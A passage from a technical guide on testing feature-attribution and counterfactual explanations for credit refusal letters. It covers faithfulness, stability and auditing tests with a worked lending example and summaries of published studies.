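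*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME with random attributions on many models that predicted about equally well. On Californian house prices, the rank score for faithfulness was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME, while random attributions scored about 0. On wine quality, which the models predicted from 11 correlated chemical measurements, the scores were only 0.29 and 0.31. Both methods beat chance, but a lender could not safely use a ranking as weak as the one for wine to identify the main reasons for a decision.

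### How the replacement values decide the winner

The applicant's attributions against reference B rank the missed payment first, then income, then debt. They are as exact as those against reference A. The table shows the scores after each removal.

| Order of removal | New values from A | New values from B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, missed payment, income (attributions against A) | 55, 60, 70 | 37, 52, 57 |
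| Missed payment, income, debt (attributions against B) | 50, 60, 70 | 50, 55, 57 |

Each ranking scores better when the removal test uses the same reference as the ranking. A supplier could therefore make its tool look better by choosing a test that uses the tool's reference.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem with image classifiers. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, and the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement values. They also proved that the ranking can change this way even for a linear model. If the test replaces features with zero, integrated gradients and occlusion are among the methods with the best possible score. If it adds random noise to the features instead, the best scores go to methods that report the model's weights and ignore the size of the inputs.

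Replacement values can also create impossible cases. If the lender stores income twice and the engineer raises only one copy from 30 to 40, an opaque model may react erratically. Under the test, that reaction would count as evidence that income matters.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrated this flaw by blanking out random pixels. Scattered blanks disturbed the classifier whether or not the removed pixels held useful information, which inflated the scores of methods that highlight isolated pixels.

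More realistic replacements can leave in the information they are meant to remove. For example, the lender sends a reminder letter to everyone who misses a payment. If the engineer replaces the missed-payment value using people who also received a letter, all of whom missed a payment, the value stays at 1. The score does not change, so the missed payment wrongly appears irrelevant. None of the existing replacement rules that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the images realistic.

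The reverse test starts with an empty image and adds the most important pixels first. It ranked methods more consistently, but about 80% of its score came from highly unrealistic images. Consistent results are therefore weak evidence that a test is sound.

For a refusal letter, the lender should run the removal test with the same reference that the letter uses, because the letter explains the gap from that reference. The lender should change duplicate columns together, and repeat the test with a second reference to see how much the result depends on the choice of reference.

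### Retraining without the features

In a remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test, an engineer takes the features ranked most important in the explanation, replaces them with their averages throughout the data, and trains a new model. The new model is trained on these averages, so they no longer cause errors just by being unfamiliar. The faster accuracy falls as more features are replaced, the better the ranking.

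Katakam ran this test on census income data and on the credit card data, removing between 5% and 50% of the features. The five methods nearly tied. On the income data, accuracy at first rose for four of them, from 81.5% to about 82%, probably because correlated features compensated for the removed ones.

The credit result provides little evidence about the methods because accuracy could not show which features mattered. Across the removal levels, average accuracy was between 75% and 77%, depending on the method, below the roughly 78% achieved by predicting that nobody defaults.

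The test also requires a lot of computation. Katakam trained 200 models, which took about seven hours on one powerful graphics processor. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, propose a test for images that avoids retraining and needs up to 99% less computation. They also found that the shape of the removed area can reveal information about the image, which distorts the results of such tests.

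A more basic objection is that ROAR examines a different model from the one that refused the applicant. If the lender retrained without missed payments, the new model could predict equally well from the reminder letter. The test would then suggest that missed payments were unimportant, even though a missed payment had lowered the applicant's score by 15 points. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes this distinction about a related method, which measures how useful a feature is for training a type of model. This measure helps an engineer choose features for the next model, but it does not explain a decision by the current one.

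### Randomizing the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A faithful explanation should change substantially as the weights are replaced. They also compared explanations of models trained on randomly shuffled labels with those of properly trained models.

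Simple gradients and GradCAM, which highlights regions of an image, passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, and a variant of GradCAM that uses it failed because their pictures hardly changed after the researchers destroyed everything the model had learned. Those pictures also resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using any model.

Visual inspection is not enough to test an explanation, because an explanation of a broken model can still look sound. In a test of integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after researchers had randomized several of the model's layers, but the signs of the attributions had become unrelated to the original ones almost immediately.

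A lender can run this check in minutes on a model with few features. A tool that ranks features by how unusual the applicant's values are would fail, because its ranking would stay the same after the lender randomized the model's weights. But a tool that computed exact Shapley values and then reversed their order would pass, because its output changes with the model. Passing is therefore only a minimum requirement.

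*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the data and task. Guided Backpropagation, for example, passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A lender should therefore run the check on its own data before rejecting a tool that failed elsewhere.

### Questions that attributions cannot answer

Some limits would remain even if a tool passed every test. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference in score and which treat the parts of an additive model separately. They asked whether a user could tell from an attribution what happens when one feature changes moderately.

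Suppose two lenders both give 10 points less for an income of 30 than for an income of 40, and income does not interact with other features. Against reference A, the applicant's income is assigned −10 at both lenders. The first lender's score rises by one point for every extra thousand, while the second's falls until income reaches 33 and then climbs steeply. Raising income to 32 would therefore help at the first lender and hurt at the second, but the applicant cannot tell this from the −10.

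The theorem generalises this example. If the reference data include values outside the range the user asks about, and the type of model is flexible enough to vary freely there, as ordinary neural networks are, then no way of interpreting the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

This is a worst case over all models of that type, so trained models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including one about credit approvals, with ten neural networks for each. They tested whether explanations could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, though not reliably.

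The theorem does not apply to linear models, and the gradient gives the right answer for very small changes. For larger changes, a user can query the model. For example, a lender can learn whether an income of 32 would help by entering 32.

Broader questions take more queries. Suppose a model's output cannot change faster than its input, and an auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random queries would have a 92% chance of detecting this for one feature. For ten features that change together, they estimate that a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. A bank can run that many in minutes, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

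Attributions to individual features can also fail when those features are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that this can happen even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions to whole groups can succeed where individual ones fail. This is another reason to group correlated features before computing attributions.

### Shapley values that misrank features

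Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of features that guarantee the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. For yes-or-no features with every combination equally likely, they found cases in which irrelevant features got larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

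*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example that can easily be adapted to lending. Suppose everyone with a guarantor scores 60. Without a guarantor, homeowners score 70 and everyone else scores 30. An applicant with a guarantor and a home scores 60, and the average score over the four combinations is 55.

Learning about the guarantor first raises the expected score from 55 to 60. Learning about the home first raises it from 55 to 65, and learning about the guarantor then lowers it to 60. The guarantor's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, +5 and −5, which is 0. The home's contributions are +10 and 0, so its Shapley value is +5. Yet having a guarantor is enough to give this applicant a score of 60, with or without a home.

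Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model with the same fault, so the problem does not depend on yes-or-no features or sudden jumps. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misranking can occur with any number of yes-or-no features.

An applicant who read that owning a home had helped would believe something false about their own case. The Shapley value is still mathematically defensible, because the two definitions measure different things. Shapley values average over situations in which the lender does not yet know about the applicant's guarantor, and in those situations owning a home does raise the expected score.

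Models that add up separate effects avoid the worst of this, because a feature that cannot change the score gets an attribution of zero. But a relevant feature can also get zero if the applicant's value has the same effect as the reference value. For example, an income of 40 gets zero when compared with reference A.

The researchers' remedy keeps Shapley's formula but gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, so in the example the guarantor gets the whole score. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the usual way of valuing sets of features. In experiments by Létoffé and colleagues, the new rankings agreed fairly well with SHAP's on a small decision tree, with an average overlap of 0.84 out of 1. For boosted trees on three datasets, the average overlap ranged from 0.05 to 0.43. The choice of definition can therefore change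 the ranking substantially, but the experiments don't show which ranking would serve an applicant better.

### When an explanation rules anything out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* sets a weaker requirement than a correct ranking. It considers a user who knows the type of model and one prediction, and then receives an explanation. The explanation is informative if it lets the user rule out some pattern of predictions on other cases that was consistent with what they already knew.

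SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, because the tree's predictions on any finite list of other cases can be changed without changing the applicant's attributions. The same is true even of additive models whose separate curves are trees of unlimited depth. Gradients fail for differentiable functions in general, because a function's slope at one point does not constrain its values even a short distance away. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations does not help.

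SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth, and gradients become informative if the model's slopes are limited and cannot change too quickly. The user has to know about these limits on complexity, so a lender should state its model's depth or smoothness when it gives explanations to an auditor.

Some explanations are informative even for complex models because they come with a guarantee about other cases. If the lender tells the applicant only that a debt of 15 would have led to approval, a complex model might still refuse someone with a debt of 14. If the lender also guarantees that no smaller change would have been enough, the applicant learns that every closer case leads to refusal. An if-then rule that holds without exception is also informative. Most software does not provide such guarantees, because it searches for a nearby change and may miss a closer one.

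The definition is strict in that it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty, while most people are content with what is likely. But an explanation can meet it by ruling out very little. The fraud model's 250 trees, each six questions deep, are equivalent to a single tree at most 1,500 questions deep, so the positive result for trees of limited depth should cover the model. Even so, an analyst might still learn almost nothing about other payments from an explanation.

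### What an outsider can verify

An organisation with an interest in the outcome can produce plausible but misleading explanations, so people outside it need a way to check them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies the situation where an auditor, or a group of applicants pooling their letters, sees only a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations, and cannot submit new cases.

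They treat a local explanation as a simple rule that holds in a region around the case. The invented lender might write, "We refuse everyone with an income up to 35, a debt over 15 and a missed payment." If 5% of applicants fit this description, about 50 of 1,000 pooled letters would come from such people, and a single approval among them would disprove the rule.

Narrower rules are much harder to check. If a rule has six independent conditions and each fits a tenth of applicants, only one applicant in a million meets them all. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region an explanation covers. They also describe a simple pattern for which any linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers a tiny share of the population, less than one case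 in a billion with 20 features.

Their result is less discouraging for lenders that give broad rules based on a few named features. It does not cover Shapley values, because a value such as "−15 for debt" does not define a region in which anyone could check it. Passing the check would prove only that a rule fits nearby cases, so the explanation could still mislead in other ways.

An outsider who can submit chosen cases and see the scores can check much more. For the refused applicant, eight queries cover every combination of the applicant's values and reference A's, enough to recompute all three Shapley values exactly. If the system returns only approvals and refusals, the outsider cannot recompute the −15. They can still confirm with one query that a debt of 15 leads to approval, but proving that no smaller change would be enough takes many more queries.

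*XAudit* (2022) found that explanations can significantly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs on average, though the worst cases still need many. The paper leaves auditing with incorrect explanations to future work, so an auditor who doubts the explanations cannot count on this reduction.

### What access an auditor should ask for

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model than affected people have. For a lender, a reasonable request would include:

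- the archived model, with permission to submit any case and see the exact score;
- the reference input and method settings behind each explanation;
- the full trees or weights, if the auditor needs exact attributions for a model with many features;
- a complete list of decisions, including approvals, from which the auditor draws the sample.

The auditor should first re-enter the stored inputs of past decisions and compare the new scores with the original ones, to check that the model under test made those decisions. The lender should also hand over the archived explanations before it learns which cases the auditor has chosen.

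A small random sample can reveal a common fault. If 2% of explanations are wrong, a random sample of 150 cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Such a sample could easily miss a fault that affects only a small group, so the auditor should draw separate samples from protected groups, from applicants close to the threshold and from each model version. For each sampled case, the auditor can recompute the attribution and query the model to check any specific claim in the letter.

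## Testing whether an explanation is stable

An auditor who recomputes an accurate explanation may still get different numbers. The calculation may have used different random samples, the credit register may have corrected a figure, or the lender may have changed its background data, its model or its explanation method. Each of these five causes needs its own test because each has a different remedy. For example, more sampling reduces random error but not differences caused by a change of model.

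### Four measures of change

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited sampling would give. This lender measures it in points, so staff can compare it directly with the gap between two reasons.

Rank correlation compares two rankings of the features. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Because it takes the whole list into account, it is a poor guide to whether the reasons given in a letter would change. If the first and second of 50 features swap places, the rank correlation is still 0.9999, but a letter that states only the top reason would change.

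The overlap of the top reasons compares only the highest-ranked features. The usual measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of features that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. Two lists of five features that share three have an overlap of 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.43.

The local Lipschitz estimate measures how fast the explanation changes with the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, define it as:

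L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ÷ ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for case x, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. The maximum is over all cases x′ within a small distance of x, or over nearby real cases if the features are categories that cannot change slightly. No value is ideal for every purpose, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the estimate only to compare methods. Recording debt in euros instead of thousands of euros would change the estimate, so an analyst should put the features on a common scale first.

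### Random sampling

Suppose a tool estimates the refused applicant's Shapley values from random orderings of the features, using reference A. Each ordering assigns debt a value of −10 if debt comes before the missed payment and −20 if it comes after. The standard error of debt's estimated value is therefore 5 divided by the square root of the number of orderings.

| Orderings | Standard error for debt | Runs in which the missed payment wrongly outranks debt |
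|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.2 | about 19% |
| 25 | 1 | about 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.5 | fewer than one in a million |

The ranking is more fragile than the standard error for debt suggests. Debt and the missed payment always share 25 points, so overestimating one underestimates the other by the same amount. The missed payment ranks above debt if it precedes debt in fewer than a quarter of the orderings. With five orderings, this means at most one, which happens in 6 of 32 equally likely cases.

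A fixed random seed hides this error without removing it. With five orderings, about one seed in five gives the wrong main reason, and a lender that stored one of those seeds would repeat the mistake every time.

More sampling cannot settle the order of two reasons whose exact values are equal. Income and the missed payment both have an exact value of −10, and with 25 orderings the missed payment outranks income in exactly half of all runs. A stability test should accept either order here, since the letter lists tied reasons together.

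A method's random error is also the baseline for every other test, as Patel (2026) shows in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel trained a random forest on US census data and repeatedly explained the same 120 predictions, changing only the random seed. The median rank correlation between runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Age's share of all attributions varied about five times as much with LIME. This fits the expert ratings by Sovrano and colleagues, who gave SHAP 4 out of 5 for stability and LIME 1. But KernelSHAP used about 60,000 model evaluations per person and LIME only 5,000, so some of the difference may reflect computing time.

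### A different reference input

Switching from reference A to reference B changes what the applicant is compared with, so a different main reason does not indicate instability. The stability test matters for lenders that draw their background rows at random. Suppose half of the past applicants resemble A and half resemble B. On average, the missed payment is the main reason, at 12.5 points against 8.5 for debt. If the tool draws only ten rows, debt becomes the main reason in about 5% of draws. With 100 rows, this almost never happens.

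Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ran this test on a neural network trained on breast cancer data. They explained the same network 20 times with KernelSHAP, using new background rows each time. With 50 rows, 11% of the 435 pairs of features changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. With 200 rows, the share fell to 4%. When they trained 20 networks instead, the share was 87%, so here the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of rows.

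### Small changes in the input

Another applicant has an income of 20 and one missed payment. The lender refuses this applicant at all three debt levels in the table. The attributions are exact and use reference A.

| Debt | Score | Income | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 41 | −20 | −4 | −5 |
| 15 | 40 | −20 | −5 | −5 |
| 16 | 29 | −20 | −11 | −10 |

Between debts of 14 and 15, the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input is 1. Between 15 and 16, this ratio is the square root of 6² + 5², or 7.8. Between 15 and 15.1, it is 71, and it grows without limit as the second debt falls towards 15. The local Lipschitz estimate therefore depends on how close the search comes to the jump.

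By this measure the explanation is badly unstable, but it is correct, because the model's score itself drops sharply when a debt above 15 triggers the joint deduction. An explanation that moved only from −5 to −6 would omit 10 of the 11 points this applicant lost because of the extra thousand of debt.

Smoothing would produce such an explanation. Suppose the tool averages the attributions over all debts within 5 of the real one. At a debt of 15, half of that range lies above the jump, so debt gets −7.5. At 16, it gets −9. The measured change between the two cases falls from 7.8 to 1.6. But at a debt of 15 the explanation now includes part of a deduction that the lender never made, and the attributions add up to −35 when the true gap is −30.

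The same trade-off appears in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021). SmoothGrad averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of a case. The paper proves that the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad, and of a variant of LIME, is at most the model's steepest gradient divided by twice the width of the noise. Doubling the noise therefore halves this limit, even though the model itself has not changed. In the extreme case, a lender that gave every applicant the same explanation, such as "debt too high", would have perfectly stable explanations.

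Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that an explanation which varies arbitrarily across similar cases is "worse than no explanation at all", because it gives a false impression of transparency. Leonelli blames the use of simple models as substitutes for complex ones. The objection is fair for a tool that gives a different main reason when the random seed changes, but it does not apply to the table above, which involves no substitute model and no arbitrary variation.

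A test can easily confuse an unstable explanation method with an unstable model, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's early experiments show. They trained random forests on standard tabular datasets and searched near each test case for the neighbour whose LIME or SHAP explanation differed most relative to its distance from that case. Some nearly identical cases got considerably different explanations. But a random forest's output jumps wherever its trees split, so part of this instability may have accurately reflected the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola doubted that explanations should always be stable when the model is not. They argued that someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs an explanation that leaves it out. A refusal letter has to describe what the model did, so in this respect it is like an explanation used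 for debugging.

A more realistic test uses changes as small as ordinary recording errors. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) made 20 copies of each of 100 cases, adding random noise of about 3% to the numerical features. They then compared the exact SHAP values of the copies with those of the original cases. Their score is 1 minus the average change as a fraction of the explanation's original size, with more weight on higher-ranked features. Changing the debt from 15 to 16 in the table would give a score of about 0.81.

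On the German Credit dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the average was 0.97 for a random forest and 0.89 for XGBoost. A lender that chose its model by the stability of its explanations would have chosen the random forest, which was worse at identifying bad loans, with an F1 score of 0.49 against 0.60 for XGBoost. (F1 combines the share of bad loans caught with the share of flagged loans that were actually bad.)

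Averages can also hide fragile cases. One model of staff departures had an average score of 0.70, but individual scores ranged from 0 to 0.89. A lender should therefore report both the average and the number of refusals that fail the test.

Patel tested a change of this kind by replacing everyone's age with the midpoint of an age band before the model received it, using six sets of bands. KernelSHAP's attribution to age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its random error. LIME's attribution changed by more than its random error with only two of the six sets, so an analyst who had not measured that error might have reported an effect for all six. The top three features typically stayed the same, but for 45% to 94% of people, KernelSHAP's attribution to age changed by well over its random error while the predicted class stayed the same. A letter that only lists reasons would therefore rarely have changed,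 but one that states points often would have.

An engineer should record the score of every altered case to tell a faithful change in the explanation from a faulty one. With a fixed reference, changes in exact Shapley values add up to the change in the score. In the table, −6 and −5 add up to the drop from 40 to 29. If the attributions change a lot while the score stays the same, their changes must cancel out. The engineer should first rule out sampling error and then check whether the model really offsets one feature against another.

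### A retrained model

A Rashomon set is a group of models that fit the same data about equally well. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that their attributions often conflict. Suppose the lender also records savings, and every past applicant's savings were half their income. The original formula adds one point per thousand of income. Another formula adds 0.2 points per thousand of income and 1.6 per thousand of savings, which gives each past applicant the same score as the original. The refused applicant has savings of 15, and reference A has 20.

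| Formula | Income | Savings | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | −10 | 0 | −15 | −10 |
| Income and savings | −2 | −8 | −15 | −10 |

Caraker and colleagues prove this in general and checked the proof by computer. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same when the lender replaces one model with the other must be unfaithful to one of them. The lender can avoid this conflict by declaring the two features tied, but then the ranking is incomplete.

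To see how often this matters, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features swapped places in more than a tenth of comparisons. Their experiments changed the test data along with the seed, which exaggerates the effect. On the breast cancer dataset, keeping the test data the same cut the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

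Correlated features swap places only if they are also about equally important. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features but no instability. In the German Credit data, the applicant's type of job and telephone ownership swapped places in 40% of comparisons, but neither was among the four most important features.

The most important features in a credit model can stay fairly stable when the model is retrained. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical, was 0.98. But one feature from the middle of the list took 25 different ranks, between 15th and 61st. Lin and Wang warn against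 relying on features with unstable ranks in adverse action notices. However, they ranked features across all customers, and a feature in the middle of that ranking can be the main reason for one person's decision.

Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% had a different top reason for refusal under at least one of the models. This is a strict count, since a difference in one model is enough. The most common swap was between salary and bonus. A lender that grouped all five kinds as "income" would avoid swaps between them, just as "income and savings" gets −10 from both formulas in the table.

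One model can have a more stable ranking of all its features than another but a less stable set of top reasons. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, retrained six types of model 20 times to predict how medical supplies would travel. Logistic regression had the most stable ranking of all 47 features, with a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles. The ensembles' rankings varied mostly among features of little importance, and their top five features were the most stable, with overlaps of 0.76 and 0.80.

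Explanations were less consistent across types of model. The models' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other, but their top five features had an average overlap of only 0.44, or about three shared features. Replacing a model's top five SHAP features with their averages changed its predictions by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for random features. The disagreement therefore seems to reflect differences in which features the models relied on, not just errors in the explanation method.

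For unstable pairs, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models. But for the two most easily confused features in the breast cancer data, the order still changed in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. It never changed with averages of 50, but the study had only 50 models in total, so there was probably no second average to compare.

Averaging also creates a legal problem, although Caraker and colleagues call the result defensible for adverse action notices. The lender used one model to refuse the applicant, but the average mostly describes the other 24. If the model it used never scored savings, an American lender may not give savings as a reason just because other models would have scored it. The lender can solve this by basing the decision on the average score of all 25 models. Because Shapley values are linear, the average of the applicant's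 25 attributions is then an exact explanation of that score, provided that they all use the same reference.

### A different explanation method

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees considered two explanations to disagree if their top features differed or had a different order or sign. Almost nobody compared the numbers themselves, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values are on different scales.

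The team turned these answers into six measures and compared six explanation methods on several models. They called a disagreement non-trivial if fewer than 75% of features agreed or the rank correlation was below 0.5. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several people. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on the German Credit dataset, which has more features.

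Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Near the refused applicant, LIME would show that each extra thousand of income adds one point, each extra thousand of debt subtracts one and the missed payment subtracts 15. The Shapley values against reference A are −10 for income, −15 for debt and −10 for the missed payment. The top reason and the sign for income both differ, but both results are correct because the methods measure different things. A test of agreement makes sense only for methods that measure the same thing against the same reference.

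Practitioners rarely settle disagreements this way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants mostly chose based on a method's theory or publication date, their own intuition, or the habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data. Choosing by intuition is risky for a lender, because an explanation that confirms what staff expect will not reveal a fault in the model.

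Rankings of explanation methods by stability are also an unreliable guide. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME and the counterfactual method DiCE on decision trees and logistic regression. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested a neural network on two credit-related datasets and found that SHAP and LIME both scored below 0.5 out of 1 for stability, far behind DeepLIFT, a method designed for such networks. The studies used different models and measures, so a lender has to test its own combination of model and explanation method.

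### A test protocol

The lender should draw about 200 past refusals, including some from every model version and some close to the threshold of 50. It should start with the sampling test, because the other results mean little until it knows the random error.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Repeats | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random seed | Case, model, reference, method | 30 | Standard error, and whether the letter's reasons change |
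| Reference | The background rows drawn | Case, model, method, number of rows | 30 | Whether the letter's reasons change |
| Input | Each figure, by a plausible recording error | Model, reference, method, seed | 20 altered copies | Change in the attributions next to the change in the score |
| Retraining | The training seed, then the training sample | Cases, reference, method | 5 models, then 25 if the order of any reasons is in doubt | Overlap of the main reasons, and which features swap |
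| Method | The explanation method | Case, model, reference | Each suitable method | Overlap of the main reasons |

Five reruns are too few for the sampling test. A tool that changes the main reason in 10% of runs would pass a test with five reruns 59% of the time, but one with 30 reruns only 4% of the time.

Caraker and colleagues suggest using five models to check whether an explanation is stable under retraining. The analyst measures the gap between two features in each model, then divides the average gap by its standard error. If income leads savings by 10, −6, 4, −2 and 9 points, the average is 3 and the ratio is about 1. They treat any ratio below 1.96 as a tie. That limit is too low for letters, because by their own formula a pair that just passes would still be in the opposite order in about 19% of single models. A lender that wants the order to hold in 95% of models should require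 a ratio of about 3.7.

The lender should apply the tolerances already in its requirements for the four audiences, because published thresholds don't account for how much a mistake could harm the reader. Under Krishna and colleagues' 75% rule, two letters with four reasons each could differ in one reason and still count as agreeing. The lender's requirement for the applicant is that the letter's reasons stay the same in all 30 reruns, except for ties that the letter already lists together.

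The auditor's limit of 0.1 points is realistic only if the tool uses the stored seed or an exact method. With new seeds, it would need about 9,600 orderings to get within 0.1 points of the exact value for debt 95% of the time. The engineer can accept more variation, as long as the suspected fault appears in every run. The loan officer's screen needs no separate test if it shows the archived explanation.

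What to do after a failure depends on the test:

- Sampling: use more orderings, pair each with its reverse or switch to an exact method. If two reasons are still within the random error of each other, list both.
- Reference: use more background rows, then archive them and use the same ones for every applicant.
- Input: compare the explanation with the score. If both jump, leave the explanation alone and ask whether the model should jump there. If a recording error could have carried the applicant over the jump, check the record before sending the letter.
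- Retraining: explain the model that made the decision, and group features that keep swapping places. Tell auditors which ones swap and how often.
- Method: work out which question each method answers, and keep the one that fits the letter. If two methods answer the same question and still disagree, the faithfulness tests should decide between them. A majority vote would not help, because several methods can share the same fault.

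If the letter's reasons still change after these steps, the lender should not simply send the first version it generated. It can have a person review the refusal, or replace the model with one whose reasons can be read directly from the model itself.

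## Testing whether a person can contest or change the decision

A refusal letter can give accurate, stable reasons and still leave the applicant unsure what to do next. The applicant in the running example wanted to know whether the refusal was wrong and what would change it. A counterfactual explanation directly states what would change the decision, and many researchers hope it also helps the applicant judge whether the decision was wrong.

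### How a search finds a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed what became the standard method. Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit the data. Their search leaves the weights alone and adjusts the person's data until the output reaches a target, by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

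Here x is the applicant's data, x′ the altered data, f(x′) the new score, y′ the target of 50, and d the distance between x and x′. λ sets how heavily the gap between the new score and the target counts, and the computer raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

The distance is the sum of the absolute changes in each feature, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median gap between people's values and the median value, so a change counts for less if customers differ widely on that feature. Adding up absolute changes also favours solutions that alter only a few features, which shortens the sentence in the letter.

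Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 5 for debt. For missed payments it is zero, because most people have none, so dividing by it fails. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation in such cases, say 0.5 here. Raising income to 45 then has a distance of 1.5, lowering debt to 15 a distance of 1, and clearing the missed payment a distance of 2. With λ at 0.001, changing nothing gives the lowest loss, 0.001 × 15² = 0.225. With λ at 0.01, the loss from changing nothing rises to 2.25, so the search lowers the debt.

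Wachter and colleagues used a gradient-based search. Starting from the applicant's own data, it would miss this formula's 10-point jump at a debt of 15 and raise income instead. They reduced this risk by starting from several random points and keeping the best result. The other results can serve as alternatives. With only three features, the lender can try every realistic value instead.

### Which features may change

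Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average predicted grade. With a plain squared distance, the search produced fractional and negative values for race. When they allowed only the two values used to code race, one student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Measuring distance in median absolute deviations (MADs) avoided such out-of-range grades. The search then changed only the exam score for the white students, but for both Black students it also changed race to white.

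A counterfactual that changes a person's race gives them nothing they can act on, but it is valuable evidence that the model depended on race. A lender giving advice should therefore prevent the search for counterfactuals from changing age or race, while someone checking for discrimination has to let them change. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

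The refused applicant has three single changes to choose from.

| Change | Distance | What it would take | Use in a new application | Use in a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income up to 45 | 1.5 | Earning half as much again | Little, for most people | Only if the lender recorded income wrongly |
| Debt down to 15 | 1 | Repaying 5 thousand | Good, if the applicant has savings | Only if the lender recorded debt wrongly |
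| No missed payment | 2 | Nothing the applicant can do now, if the entry is correct | None while the entry stays on file | Decisive, if the payment was on time |

The distances are based on how much customers differ, not on how much effort a change would require from this applicant. If the MAD for income were 20, raising income would have a distance of 0.75 and become the closest change. Without scaling, clearing the missed payment would be closest, because it changes a number by only 1.

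The suggested change should also be plausible and leave some margin. A debt of exactly 15 is at the edge of the jump, so a little card interest could raise the debt to 15.1 and lower the score to 39.9. Advising a debt of 14 would be safer. The basic method also ignores that features may affect each other, as when a second job raises income but requires a car loan.

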